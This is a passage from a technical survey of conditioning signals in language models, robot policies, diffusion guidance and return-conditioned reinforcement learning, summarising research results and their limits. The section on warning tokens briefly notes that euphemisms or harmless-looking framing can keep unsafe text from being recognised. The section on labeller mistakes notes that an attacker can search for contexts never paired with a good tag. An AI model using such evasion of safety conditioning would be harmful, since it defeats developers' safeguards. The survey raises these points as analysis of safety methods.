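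*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar comparison with larger models, of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. One version is trained without the documents that a scorer rated harmful. Others keep the original documents and add written reflections to selected ones, because a reflection can give reasons and a single token can't.

### Labels that also speed up learning

Korbak and colleagues needed a scorer for each aim. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead returned to using the site address, a label that almost every web page already has. They put the address before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. They computed the loss only on the documents, because training the model to predict the addresses too had slightly lowered its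 test results.

This model, with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning after training on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training reached 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training with different data, the average moved by about 0.1 points, so the one-point gain is probably real.

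The final stage of training, without addresses, was essential. A model that saw an address before every document learned to rely on the addresses, and averaged only 50.3% when tested without them. On one test of common sense it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary model.

The addresses also work as controls. On the same common-sense test, without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first made toxic output several times less likely than in ordinary generation, according to the same classifier that Korbak and colleagues used. English Wikipedia supplied only about 0.25% of the training documents, so a label can become useful even if it is rare in training.

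### What happens when the label is missing

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this reliance with artificial languages, in which a program can check every answer. Each grammar expands a starting symbol into a string in five steps. Each step has two possible sets of rules, so there are $2^5 = 32$ grammars. A label gives the set used at the first step, the first three steps or all five. Half of the training strings had the label, and the other half had blanks in its place.

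The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled string and counted how often it completed the string without breaking the rules.

| Steps revealed by the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| First step | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| First three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
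| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given a five-token prompt, the model trained on full labels never produced a correct string, while the model trained without labels succeeded four times out of five. With longer prompts, this difference disappeared, and partial labels gave a modest advantage.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of weighted average as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example, with the missing label in place of the unknown source. Training with labels makes it easier for a model to learn how text in each grammar continues, but gives it less practice at working out the grammar from the text. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' activations. After five tokens, classifiers for the models with three or five labelled steps did no better than chance. After 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

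The average loss on unlabelled strings did not reveal any of this. It differed by less than 0.001 between models at every reported position, so a developer who tracked only this loss would have judged all four models equally good.

These results are compatible with the gains that Gao and colleagues found. Their main tests put five worked examples in the prompt, which gives the model plenty of text for inferring the kind of document. They also ended training with a stage without labels, whereas Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled strings throughout. Strong reliance on the label is partly an advantage for a developer who wants a control, because it makes the label effective, but it is a disadvantage for users who leave the label out and write short prompts.

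### A warning label that the model predicts

A user supplies the good tag and the web address as inputs, but a model can also learn to predict a label, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). A scorer identifies unsafe segments of the training text, and the developers insert a special warning token at random positions in those segments only. The number of warning tokens is 5% of the segment's length, so an unsafe passage of 200 tokens gets about ten.

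After training, a decoding method called Safe Beam Search uses the probability of the warning token to guide what the model writes. Beam search extends several candidate continuations in parallel and keeps the most promising ones. The safe version is less likely to keep candidates that will probably lead to the warning token. Users don't have to supply a tag for this to work, and the developer can decide how strictly to apply it.

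The alarm can be weak even when the model has learned the pattern perfectly. In unsafe text about one token in twenty is a warning, so the probability of a warning at the next position is roughly

$$p(\text{warning} \mid x) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid x).$$

If a candidate has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the warning token gets a probability of only about 2.5%, so the search has to react to small probabilities. It also depends on the model recognising unsafe text from context, which whoever writes the prompt can try to prevent with euphemisms or harmless-looking framing.

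### Limits set by the labelled data

Developers have to choose the labels before training begins. To control something else later, such as how confident the model sounds, they would have to label the data again and repeat the training. Castillo and colleagues call this the problem of pre-committing, and they respond with a much larger vocabulary of 844 learned features. *MOSAIC* (2026) instead adds controls after training. It keeps the model's weights fixed and learns fewer than ten new vectors for each category of safety rule, and a developer can insert or leave out each category's vectors. Ten categories allow 1,024 selections, and vectors that work alone may, when combined, interfere with one another or make the model refuse harmless requests.

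A control token comes to represent whatever its labelled texts have in common, regardless of its name. When Gao and colleagues replaced every web address with a random string, the model did just as well on the tests. The label only had to group documents together for the model to learn from it. Readable names do help users after training, because the model can interpret an invented address from the words in it but cannot interpret a new random string.

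Texts that share a control code can also share accidental features, which the model reproduces when given the code. When Keskar and colleagues combined their code for a diet forum with a request to translate between English and German, successive lines of output formed a coherent passage, which did not happen with the translation code alone. They attribute this to the training data, in which diet posts ran over many lines and translations were shuffled single lines. Similarly, the invented CNN addresses for 2014 and 2018 produced text that began with fragments of a video player's captions. The 2018 article also referred to Trump's "decision to leave the European Union", which was Britain's decision. The model had learned to associate such addresses with the look of a CNN page, and nothing in training tied them to accuracy.

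The model also learns the labeller's mistakes. Suppose 2% of training sentences are abusive, and the labeller misses one in ten of these but never flags a harmless sentence. The good tag then covers the 98% of sentences that are harmless and another 0.2% that are abusive. A model that learned this data perfectly would write an abusive sentence about once in every 500 when given the good tag, and longer training would not lower the rate. The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If the labeller misses every insult with a certain deliberate misspelling, the good tag gives no protection in a conversation that uses that spelling.

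Finally, a label can be used in a context where it never appeared during training, such as forum chatter labelled "encyclopedia", and training doesn't determine its effect there. Keskar and colleagues combined their code for an English-language politics forum with a French title, a pairing they did not find in the training data. The model wrote a political post in French, though nothing in its training required that. Tagging single sentences instead of whole documents exposes the model to more pairings of tag and context, because good and bad sentences then occur side by side. But an attacker can keep searching for a context that never preceded a good tag in the training data.

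## Why a network may ignore its signal

A network can learn to ignore its conditioning signal even when every training example had the right one. Suppose a model continues news stories from their opening sentence, and each story has a topic label. If the opening always makes the topic obvious, the model can predict the rest just as well without the label. Using the label then doesn't lower the training loss, so the model may ignore it when a user later puts "finance" in front of an opening about football.

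### How much a signal can save

Information theory puts a limit on what training can gain from a signal. Let $C$ be the context, $F$ the signal and $Y$ the output. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ is the average loss of the best possible predictor that sees only the context, and $H(Y \mid C, F)$ is the average loss of the best one that also sees the signal. With logarithms to base 2, both are in bits. The difference is called the conditional mutual information:

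$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C).$$

Castillo and colleagues prove that a language model cannot get its loss below $H(Y \mid C)$ unless its predictions depend on the signal. Using the signal can therefore reduce the loss by at most the mutual information.

This quantity is symmetric in $Y$ and $F$, so it also equals

$$H(F \mid C) - H(F \mid C, Y) \le H(F \mid C).$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of a label is never negative. A signal can reduce the loss by at most the uncertainty about the signal that remains once the context is known.

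Take a label with two possible values. If the context reveals it with 99% certainty, then

$$H(F \mid C) = -0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

This limit applies to the whole output, whatever its length, so over 100 tokens it averages less than a thousandth of a bit per token. If the context gives no information about the label and both values are equally likely, the limit is 1 bit. The saving reaches the limit when the label can be determined from the output, as when a program computes the label from the text, and is smaller otherwise.

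The 0.08 bits are an average, and the saving varies widely between examples. When the output determines the label, using the label saves about 0.014 bits on each example where it has the value the context suggested, and about 6.6 bits where it has the other value. Only one example in a hundred is of the second kind, but these examples account for more than four fifths of the total saving. A network therefore learns to use the signal mainly from examples in which signal and context disagree, and it can't learn to use the signal from a dataset without them.

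Castillo and colleagues designed their training data to increase how much the signal lowers the loss, partly by splicing documents together so that the context predicts less of what follows. Their model can also generate text without a signal from the user, by predicting one from the context. A predicted signal adds no information to the context, so it cannot lower the loss. Training with signals is useful because it makes the model's predictions depend on them, which gives users a way to control the output.

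### Control codes that compete with the article

The limit is on how much training can gain from a signal, but a network may use a signal poorly even when the possible gain is large. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write headlines for news articles, using a control code to request either a short headline (up to about 55 characters) or a long one. The code was correct in every training example, so the model could have relied on it completely.

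The articles also contained clues to headline length. A classifier given only the article predicted the length correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and articles with words from niche topics, such as "petfinder", tended to have short ones.

The model produced a headline of the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the length of the article's original headline, but only 64.1% of the time when the code specified the other length. Some of this gap may arise because certain stories are hard to sum up in 55 characters. However, college students wrote both short and long headlines for every article in a separate test set, so both lengths are usually possible.

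The clues in the articles were too weak to make the code redundant. Because 64% of the headlines were long, the code has an entropy of 0.94 bits without the article. A classifier that was 73% certain about every article would only reduce this to 0.84 bits. The code was therefore almost as useful for training as it would have been if the articles had contained no clues, but the model still partly followed the clues.

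Chai and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the link between context and code. The first resamples the training data, giving each example a weight of $1/w$, where $w$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to the example's actual label given only the context. Suppose that out of 100 similar articles, 99 have long headlines and one has a short headline. The long ones get a weight of about 1.01 each and the short one gets 100, so both groups have a total weight of 100. For these articles $H(F \mid C)$ rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, but the resampled data repeats the same short headline many times.

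The second method, feedback-aware self-training (FAST), creates the missing examples. A model trained in the usual way generates an output for each context paired with each code that the original example did not have. A classifier then discards the outputs that don't match their code, which removed between 25% and 40% of them. A new model is trained on the original examples and the remaining generated ones.

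Besides headlines, the tests covered search advertisements and summaries of reviews of scientific papers. Nine codes set the kind of appeal in the advertisements, and another nine set the purpose of the next sentence in the summaries. The table gives the share of outputs that matched their code when the experimenters tried every code.

| Training data | Headlines | Review summaries | Advertisements |
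|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Resampled | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| With created examples (FAST) | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

Without the classifier's check, accuracy was 7 to 12 points lower, and headlines came out worse than with the original data. Resampling helped little, which Chai and colleagues attribute to the repeated examples. When they drew 10,000 headlines without repeats, resampling improved accuracy from 71.9% to 74.2%.

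For review summaries and advertisements, the scores come from classifiers like the ones that filtered the new examples, so they may overstate how well the method works. When human judges sorted the advertisements, 58.4% matched their code with FAST and 52.1% without it. That gain of 6.3 percentage points is about half the gain measured with the classifier. Creating examples also assumes that every code suits every context. For example, if a paper's authors never replied to their reviewers, a model that has to write a sentence about the reply must invent the reply.

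### Robots that carry on with the familiar task

A vision-language-action policy is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The instruction is the conditioning signal and the images are the context. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, apply the same limit here. With instruction $\ell$, action $a$ and images $v$, it reads

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

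The right-hand side is often close to zero, because people usually record demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene. If every training scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the network needs only the image. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

Lian and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by training a policy without them and comparing it with an ordinary one on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

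| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Each scene in the first three suites belongs to one task, but in the Goal suite the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The Goal suite has ten tasks, and the policy without instructions did about as well as picking one at random.

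This shows that a policy doesn't need instructions in three of the suites, but an ordinary policy might still follow them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the instructions given to ten trained policies. Rewording an instruction lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. One of the policies was OpenVLA-OFT, from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025). Its success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5% with reworded instructions, but to 37.2% when the arm started in a different position.

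Such a result could mean that the policy handles paraphrases well or that it makes little use of the text. To distinguish these, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on the Object suite and did much worse only on the Long suite. They also changed the target named in the instruction, for example asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in a familiar scene. Success dropped almost to zero. The robots tended to go for the original target, which suggests that they didn't fail merely because they had never learned to reach for the sauce from there.

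Some policies were more sensitive to wording than others. The original OpenVLA lost 49.7 points when the instructions were reworded, and a policy called π0 lost 33.2. Unfamiliar text can disrupt a policy's movements even if the policy has not learned to follow instructions, so a drop in success is not evidence that it follows them either.

Newer tests show the same pattern. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With an added steering method, π0 still completed 79.0% of the Spatial tasks, 96.2% of the Object tasks and 69.4% of the Long tasks, but only 5.4% of the Goal tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent policy succeeded on 83.9% of tasks with reworded instructions, but cautions that this does not show that the policy understands all language variations. A policy that ignores language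 can score well on such a test. A test can show whether a policy follows instructions only if it includes scenes where different instructions require different actions.

Kim and colleagues ran such a test on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to scoop one of three ingredients into a bowl in one task and put one of three vegetables into a pot in another. Without extra measures, their policy went for the right target 33% of the time in both tasks, the same as guessing. They had collected 300 demonstrations for the pot task, partly in the hope that more data would fix the problem, but these were not enough.

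In these tasks the first image does not reveal which of three equally likely targets is correct, so the instruction adds $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information. But a scooping demonstration lasts up to 900 control steps, and the instruction matters at only a few of them, because once the arm is moving towards the raisins, the cameras show where it is going. The comparison is loose, since the policy's training loss measures distances between movements instead of bits, but it suggests why the instruction had so little influence on training.

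Kim and colleagues then used the instruction to scale and shift the image features, as in FiLM. With this change, the robot moved toward the right ingredient in all 12 scooping trials and toward the right vegetable in 79% of 24 pot trials, half of which included unfamiliar bowls as distractions. FiLM cannot add information to the demonstrations, so it presumably made it easier for the network to learn to use the instruction. It also more than doubled the number of trainable parameters, which may account for part of the gain. On LIBERO, where the policy already succeeded on the Goal suite, adding FiLM raised the average success rate only from 96.8% to 97.0%.

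Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their policy processes each example twice, once with only the images and once with the instruction as well. An extra loss term rewards internal action features that let the model recover the instruction better than it could from the images alone. This raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on a benchmark with unfamiliar simulated scenes, and from 59.2% to 80.8% on a real robot that had to pick one of four vegetables. They consider including ambiguous scenes in the training data the more fundamental solution, but re-recording the existing data would be expensive.

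### Amplifying the signal with classifier-free guidance

Image generators use a way of strengthening a signal after training, called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans introduced it in 2022 for diffusion models, which predict the noise to remove at each step. During training, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes, developers randomly drop the signal from some examples. One network thus learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ both with the signal $c$ and without it, written $\varnothing$. At each step of generation, the sampler combines the two predictions:

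$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the partly noisy image and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. At $\gamma = 0$ the signal has no effect, and at $\gamma = 1$ the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger value continues past it in the same direction. If some entry of the prediction is 2 without the signal and 3 with it, a strength of 4 gives $2 + 4 \times 1 = 6$.

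If the network ignores its signal, both predictions are 2, the bracket is zero and the result is 2 for every strength. Guidance can enlarge a small difference between the predictions, including any errors in it, but cannot create one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies a similar method to robots, contrasting an action prediction that uses the instruction with one based on vision alone. With this method, robots followed the scene instead of the instruction less often, but it cannot supply a skill that the policy never learned.

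When the network does use its signal, guidance can help a great deal. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a guidance strength of 1.5 lowered the Fréchet distance of Peebles and Xie's class-conditional image generator from 9.62 to 2.27.

The usual explanation is that guidance samples from a tilted distribution proportional to

$$p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\, p(x)^{1-\gamma},$$

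which favours images that are more likely with the signal than without it. Suppose an unwanted kind of image has probability 10% without the signal and 1% with it. At a strength of 3, its weight is $0.01^3 / 0.1^2 = 0.0001$, and the weight of everything else is $0.99^3 / 0.9^2 \approx 1.2$. The unwanted kind then has a probability of about 0.008%, which is very low but not zero. If the signal makes no difference and the probability is 10% in both cases, the tilt leaves it at 10%.

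However, *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that guidance doesn't sample from this distribution. The sampler tilts noisy versions of the two distributions, which gives a different result from tilting first and then adding noise. For example, suppose the two distributions are bell curves centred on zero, with variance 1 given the signal and 2 without it. Tilting them at a strength of 3 gives a curve with variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises that to 1.5. Adding the noise first gives variances of 2 and 3, and tilting those curves gives a variance of 1.2.

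For the same two curves, Bradley and Nakkiran worked out exactly what guidance produces with two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM. DDPM adds fresh randomness at each step, and DDIM does not. The table lists the variances their formulas give.

| Guidance strength | Tilted distribution | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

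The outputs that fit the signal have a variance of 1, so even the intended tilt reduces variety, and both samplers reduce it further. The errors can also affect more than the variance. In a second example, the data forms two well-separated clusters and the signal selects one. The tilted distribution is almost the same as the chosen cluster, but the guided samples had a shifted average, and DDIM's were also lopsided.

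Bradley and Nakkiran prove that, in the limit of very small steps, DDPM with guidance alternates between removing noise as an ordinary conditional model would and moving the sample towards a tilted distribution with strength $2\gamma - 1$. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) shows that the guided predictions are not correct for the tilted distribution or for any other distribution of data. It proposes starting from an unguided sample, then repeatedly adding noise and removing it with guidance, which approximately samples the tilted distribution. With ordinary guidance, a developer cannot rely on a figure such as 0.008% even if the network has learned both predictions perfectly.

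## Conditioning on a desired outcome

A control code such as "Reviews" describes the output itself. A conditioning signal can also describe what the output should lead to, such as a score of 500 in a video game. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the return is the total reward over a run. A return-conditioned policy takes a return as its signal, so a user can request a high return.

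### Labelling past behaviour with its results

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy conditioned on a desired outcome, using recorded runs, many of them far from expert. Before each state and action they put the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run. If a run earned rewards of 2, 0 and 5, its labels are 7, 5 and 5. A transformer learns to predict each action from the labels, states and actions that came before it.

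When the policy is in use, the return-to-go isn't known until the run ends, so the user supplies a target instead. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target. If the user asks for 7 and the first reward is 2, the target becomes 5.

In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in a third, and it received a reward only at the door. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. A return-conditioned policy trained on 1,000 random runs succeeded 71.8% of the time when conditioned on success, while plain imitation of the same runs succeeded 1.4% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the return-conditioned policy reached 94.6%.

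Imitating only the successful runs did equally well, at 95.1%, so here the request worked much like a filter on the data. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, Chen and colleagues again found little difference between asking for a high return and imitating the best tenth of the data. The request helped far more on Atari games, where they had kept only 1% of the available data. On Breakout, the policy scored 267.5 (a professional player scores 100), while imitating the best tenth gave 28.5, so the network had apparently learned something from the poor runs too.

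### Asking for luck

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a perfectly trained policy of this kind does. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be how often the data uses action $a$ in state $s$, and let $g$ be the requested return. By Bayes' rule, the policy chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

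It takes the behaviour in the data and gives more weight to actions that were more often followed by a return of $g$.

Suppose action A always pays 1, and action B pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The data uses both equally often. Every record with a return of 10 used B, so

$$\pi(B \mid 10) = 0.5 \times \frac{0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05} = 1.$$

A user who asks for 10 therefore always gets B, whose mean payoff is 0.5. Plain imitation, which picks each action half the time, would average 0.75. The request doubles the probability of a payoff of 10, from 2.5% to 5%, but lowers the mean payoff.

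A model conditioned on an outcome infers which actions accompanied that outcome. To find out which action would bring it about, the model would also have to account for the 19 times in 20 when B returned nothing, but the request for 10 excludes those records. More data doesn't help, because B also accompanies every 10 in a larger dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general pattern that, when outcomes depend on chance, a request for a high return favours actions that occasionally give very high returns over actions with a high average return.

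A request for 1 would have selected A, but choosing a sensible target does not always produce a good policy. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gamble with three equally used actions. One always pays 1, and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the records with a return of 1 used the losing action, so a policy asked for 1 takes that action a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average.

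In another example, by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no target outcome makes the policy consistently choose the better action. The policy can be asked only for success or failure. With illustrative numbers, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, and a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Successful uses of each action make up 9% of all records, so a policy asked for success picks each half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 18% in the data and 90% for always choosing the good action.

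The request did improve on the data here, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses requests for success as a step from existing behaviour to better behaviour. A developer with a fixed set of records gets only this first step. If the agent could collect new data with its improved policy and train again, its success rate would rise to 82% and then to 89%.

### Conditions for near-optimal behaviour

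Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a request works under three conditions. The requested return must occur in the data with some probability $\alpha$ from every starting state, which they call return coverage. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that each action in each state has one fixed result except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The target must also fall by exactly the reward received at each step, which the subtraction ensures. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and a run has $H$ steps, the average return falls short of the request by at most

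$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero. The policy then achieves any return that the data covers, and is optimal if the user asks for the best achievable return. With slight randomness, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall over 10 steps is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 120, which exceeds the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

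The choice between A and B shows how the conditions interact. Dividing the payoffs by 10 puts them in the required range. Action B pays nothing 95% of the time, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the top payoff occurs in 2.5% of the data, so $\alpha = 0.025$. The limit is $0.05 \times 42 = 2.1$, although no rescaled payoff exceeds 1. The environment is fairly close to deterministic, but the requested return appears in the data only through luck.

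The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network that can learn the pattern exactly. A finite dataset may contain too few examples of the desired return, even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic environment with four states in which the returns that favour the better first action occur with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$ in a run of $H$ steps. For 20 steps, that is at most one run in ten billion. Requesting more common returns makes the worse action more likely.

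Good behaviour may also be spread across several runs. Suppose one run earns 5 on its first leg and 0 on its second, another earns 0 and then 5, and both pass through the same midpoint. Joining the good legs would earn 10, but no run in the data earns that much. If the user asks for 5 and the policy takes the good first leg, the remaining target drops to 0, so the policy then takes the bad second leg. Methods based on dynamic programming, which compute the value of each step from the value of the next, can join the two good legs. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) notes that a policy asked only for returns found in the data does no better than the best run in it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the difficulty of joining runs the central limitation of conditioning on return.

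### Conditioning on what the agent can influence

Paster and colleagues change the label so that it no longer depends on luck. They prove that a policy can reliably achieve a goal exactly when knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 10 does not meet this condition, because B produces its reward 5% of the time overall but 100% of the time in runs that returned 10.

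Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Training rewards it for clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises it for clusters that help a second network to predict the environment's responses.
2. The method computes the average return of the runs in each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions given the state and this average, which replaces the return of the individual run.

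In the choice between A and B, clustering by action would label every use of A with 1 and every use of B with 0.5. Requesting the highest label, now 1, would then select A.

In the three-action gamble by Paster and colleagues, the best policy conditioned on ordinary returns earned −0.02 on average, while ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where random new tiles appear, conditioning on ordinary returns won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Using all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve conditioning on ordinary returns. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, solved the gamble and won 70% of the 2048 games.

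ESPER depends on a network that predicts the environment reasonably well. If that network misses a pattern in the environment's responses, the first stage cannot detect that a cluster reflects luck. Training with opposing objectives can also be unstable, and different clusterings of the same data can lead to different policies. Still, the results indicate that the choice of label caused much of the failure, since the policy network and its training code were the same in both cases.

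Most standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Atari games and simulated robots are more predictable than driving or conversation. They are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so repeating the actions of a successful run usually succeeds again.

### Requests above anything in the data

Users often want better behaviour than the data contains, so they request a return that no recorded run achieved. Training doesn't determine how the network responds to such a request. Chen and colleagues report that their policy could sometimes extrapolate, for example on the Atari game Seaquest.

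*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. Both were trained to control a simulated two-legged walker. On data with mostly low returns, RvS's performance dropped sharply once the requested return passed a certain point. Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady, but it did not necessarily achieve the higher returns requested.

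Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was stable because its attention could ignore the return token. To test this, they combined the return and the state in a single token, so the network could not ignore the return. The modified policy followed the requested return closely, but its performance fell quickly when that return was outside the range of the data. The original transformer was therefore stable partly because the return had little control over its behavior.

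Their remedy trains the policy on extreme requests. They add random positive amounts to the labels of the runs with the highest returns, so that the labels exceed every return in the data, and train RvS to take actions close to the recorded ones. RvS thus learns to respond to an impossibly high request by acting roughly as in the best runs. They also sample high-return runs more often. Together, these changes improved RvS by 18% on a set of simulated robot tasks. Only the more frequent sampling suits Decision Transformer, which improved by 8% with that change alone.

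### How closely returns follow requests

Some users want a moderate return, for example to match a computer opponent to a beginner's skill. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that Decision Transformer overshot every target they set for a simulated four-legged robot. The network's first attention layer gave most of its weight to states and little to the requested returns. Their version adds cross-attention that attends only to the returns, and uses each return to scale and shift the features of the matching state and action. These changes reduced the gap between requested and actual returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

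Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured a smaller benefit from the same design. They varied the requested return widely, ran each policy 30 times per request and computed the root mean squared error, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The average error over nine robot datasets was 21.4 for Decision Transformer and 18.6 for the version by Tanaka and colleagues.

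Their own method, Q-ALIGN DT, uses a second network to estimate the reward each action will lead to. During training, they randomly raise or lower the request and apply a penalty if the estimated reward moves in the opposite direction. They compare it with QT and QCS, two methods that push the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated reward. The scores in the table are Yang and Zhang's, averaged here over the nine datasets.

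| Method | Average score | Average error in following requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS earn high scores but match the requested return least closely, because they pursue a high return even when the user asks for a low one. A benchmark that records only the best score would therefore rank them above Decision Transformer, which is easier to control.

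Control was weakest on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With one dataset, Decision Transformer scored 42.6 and had an error of 29.2. If requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scored 42.6 would have an error of about 30, so the request had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect match on the same robot with a different dataset, but Yang and Zhang found an error of 30.9 on that kind of data too. The two studies may have tested different ranges of requests.

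Q-ALIGN DT reduced the error to 12.4 on the first of these datasets and to 17.8 on the second. These figures describe performance over repeated runs, so a policy given a target score of 50 could match it on average by scoring 100 in half its runs and falling over at the start of the rest.

### Asking a language model for a high score

Developers can label a language model's replies with scores, much as they label pretraining sentences with preference tags. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) describes a method in which developers turn each reply's score into a text prompt, fine-tune the model on the prompts and replies together, and then prompt for the highest score when using the model.

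A single number says little about why a reply was good. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) therefore uses written feedback as the signal. The model learns to produce the reply $o$ to an instruction $x$ that would have drawn the feedback $c$, and the user then supplies the kind of praise they would like to give. If the training replies come from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a perfectly trained model follows

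$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o),$$

which has the same form as the rule for returns. It favours replies that tended to draw the requested feedback.

Chance can then mislead the model, as it did with A and B. Suppose careful answers always score 7, while a risky joke scores 10 with one reader in twenty and 2 with the rest. A request for 10 produces jokes, which score 2.4 on average. If developers collect many ratings for each reply and use the mean as its label, the joke's label is 2.4 and a request for 7 produces careful answers. Averaging removes the effect of which reader happens to rate a reply, but not errors that most readers share, such as a preference for confident answers that are wrong.

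## How far a prompt or learned prefix can change a fixed model

Training on feedback changes a model's weights, but most people who use a language model can change only the text in front of their question. That text may contain instructions, worked examples or both, and it can make the same network translate or proofread. Developers can also optimise a soft prompt without changing the weights. What either method can achieve depends on how the network already processes its input.

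### A prompt as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a predictor that isn't given the task its input comes from. A task is a way of generating sequences, and the training data mixes sequences from many tasks. The predictor with the lowest average loss on such data takes a weighted average of the predictions for each task, like the average over sources in the Wikipedia and Reddit example. A prompt is evidence that shifts the weights according to Bayes' rule. A real network only approximates this predictor, and the approximation can be poor for inputs unlike its training data.

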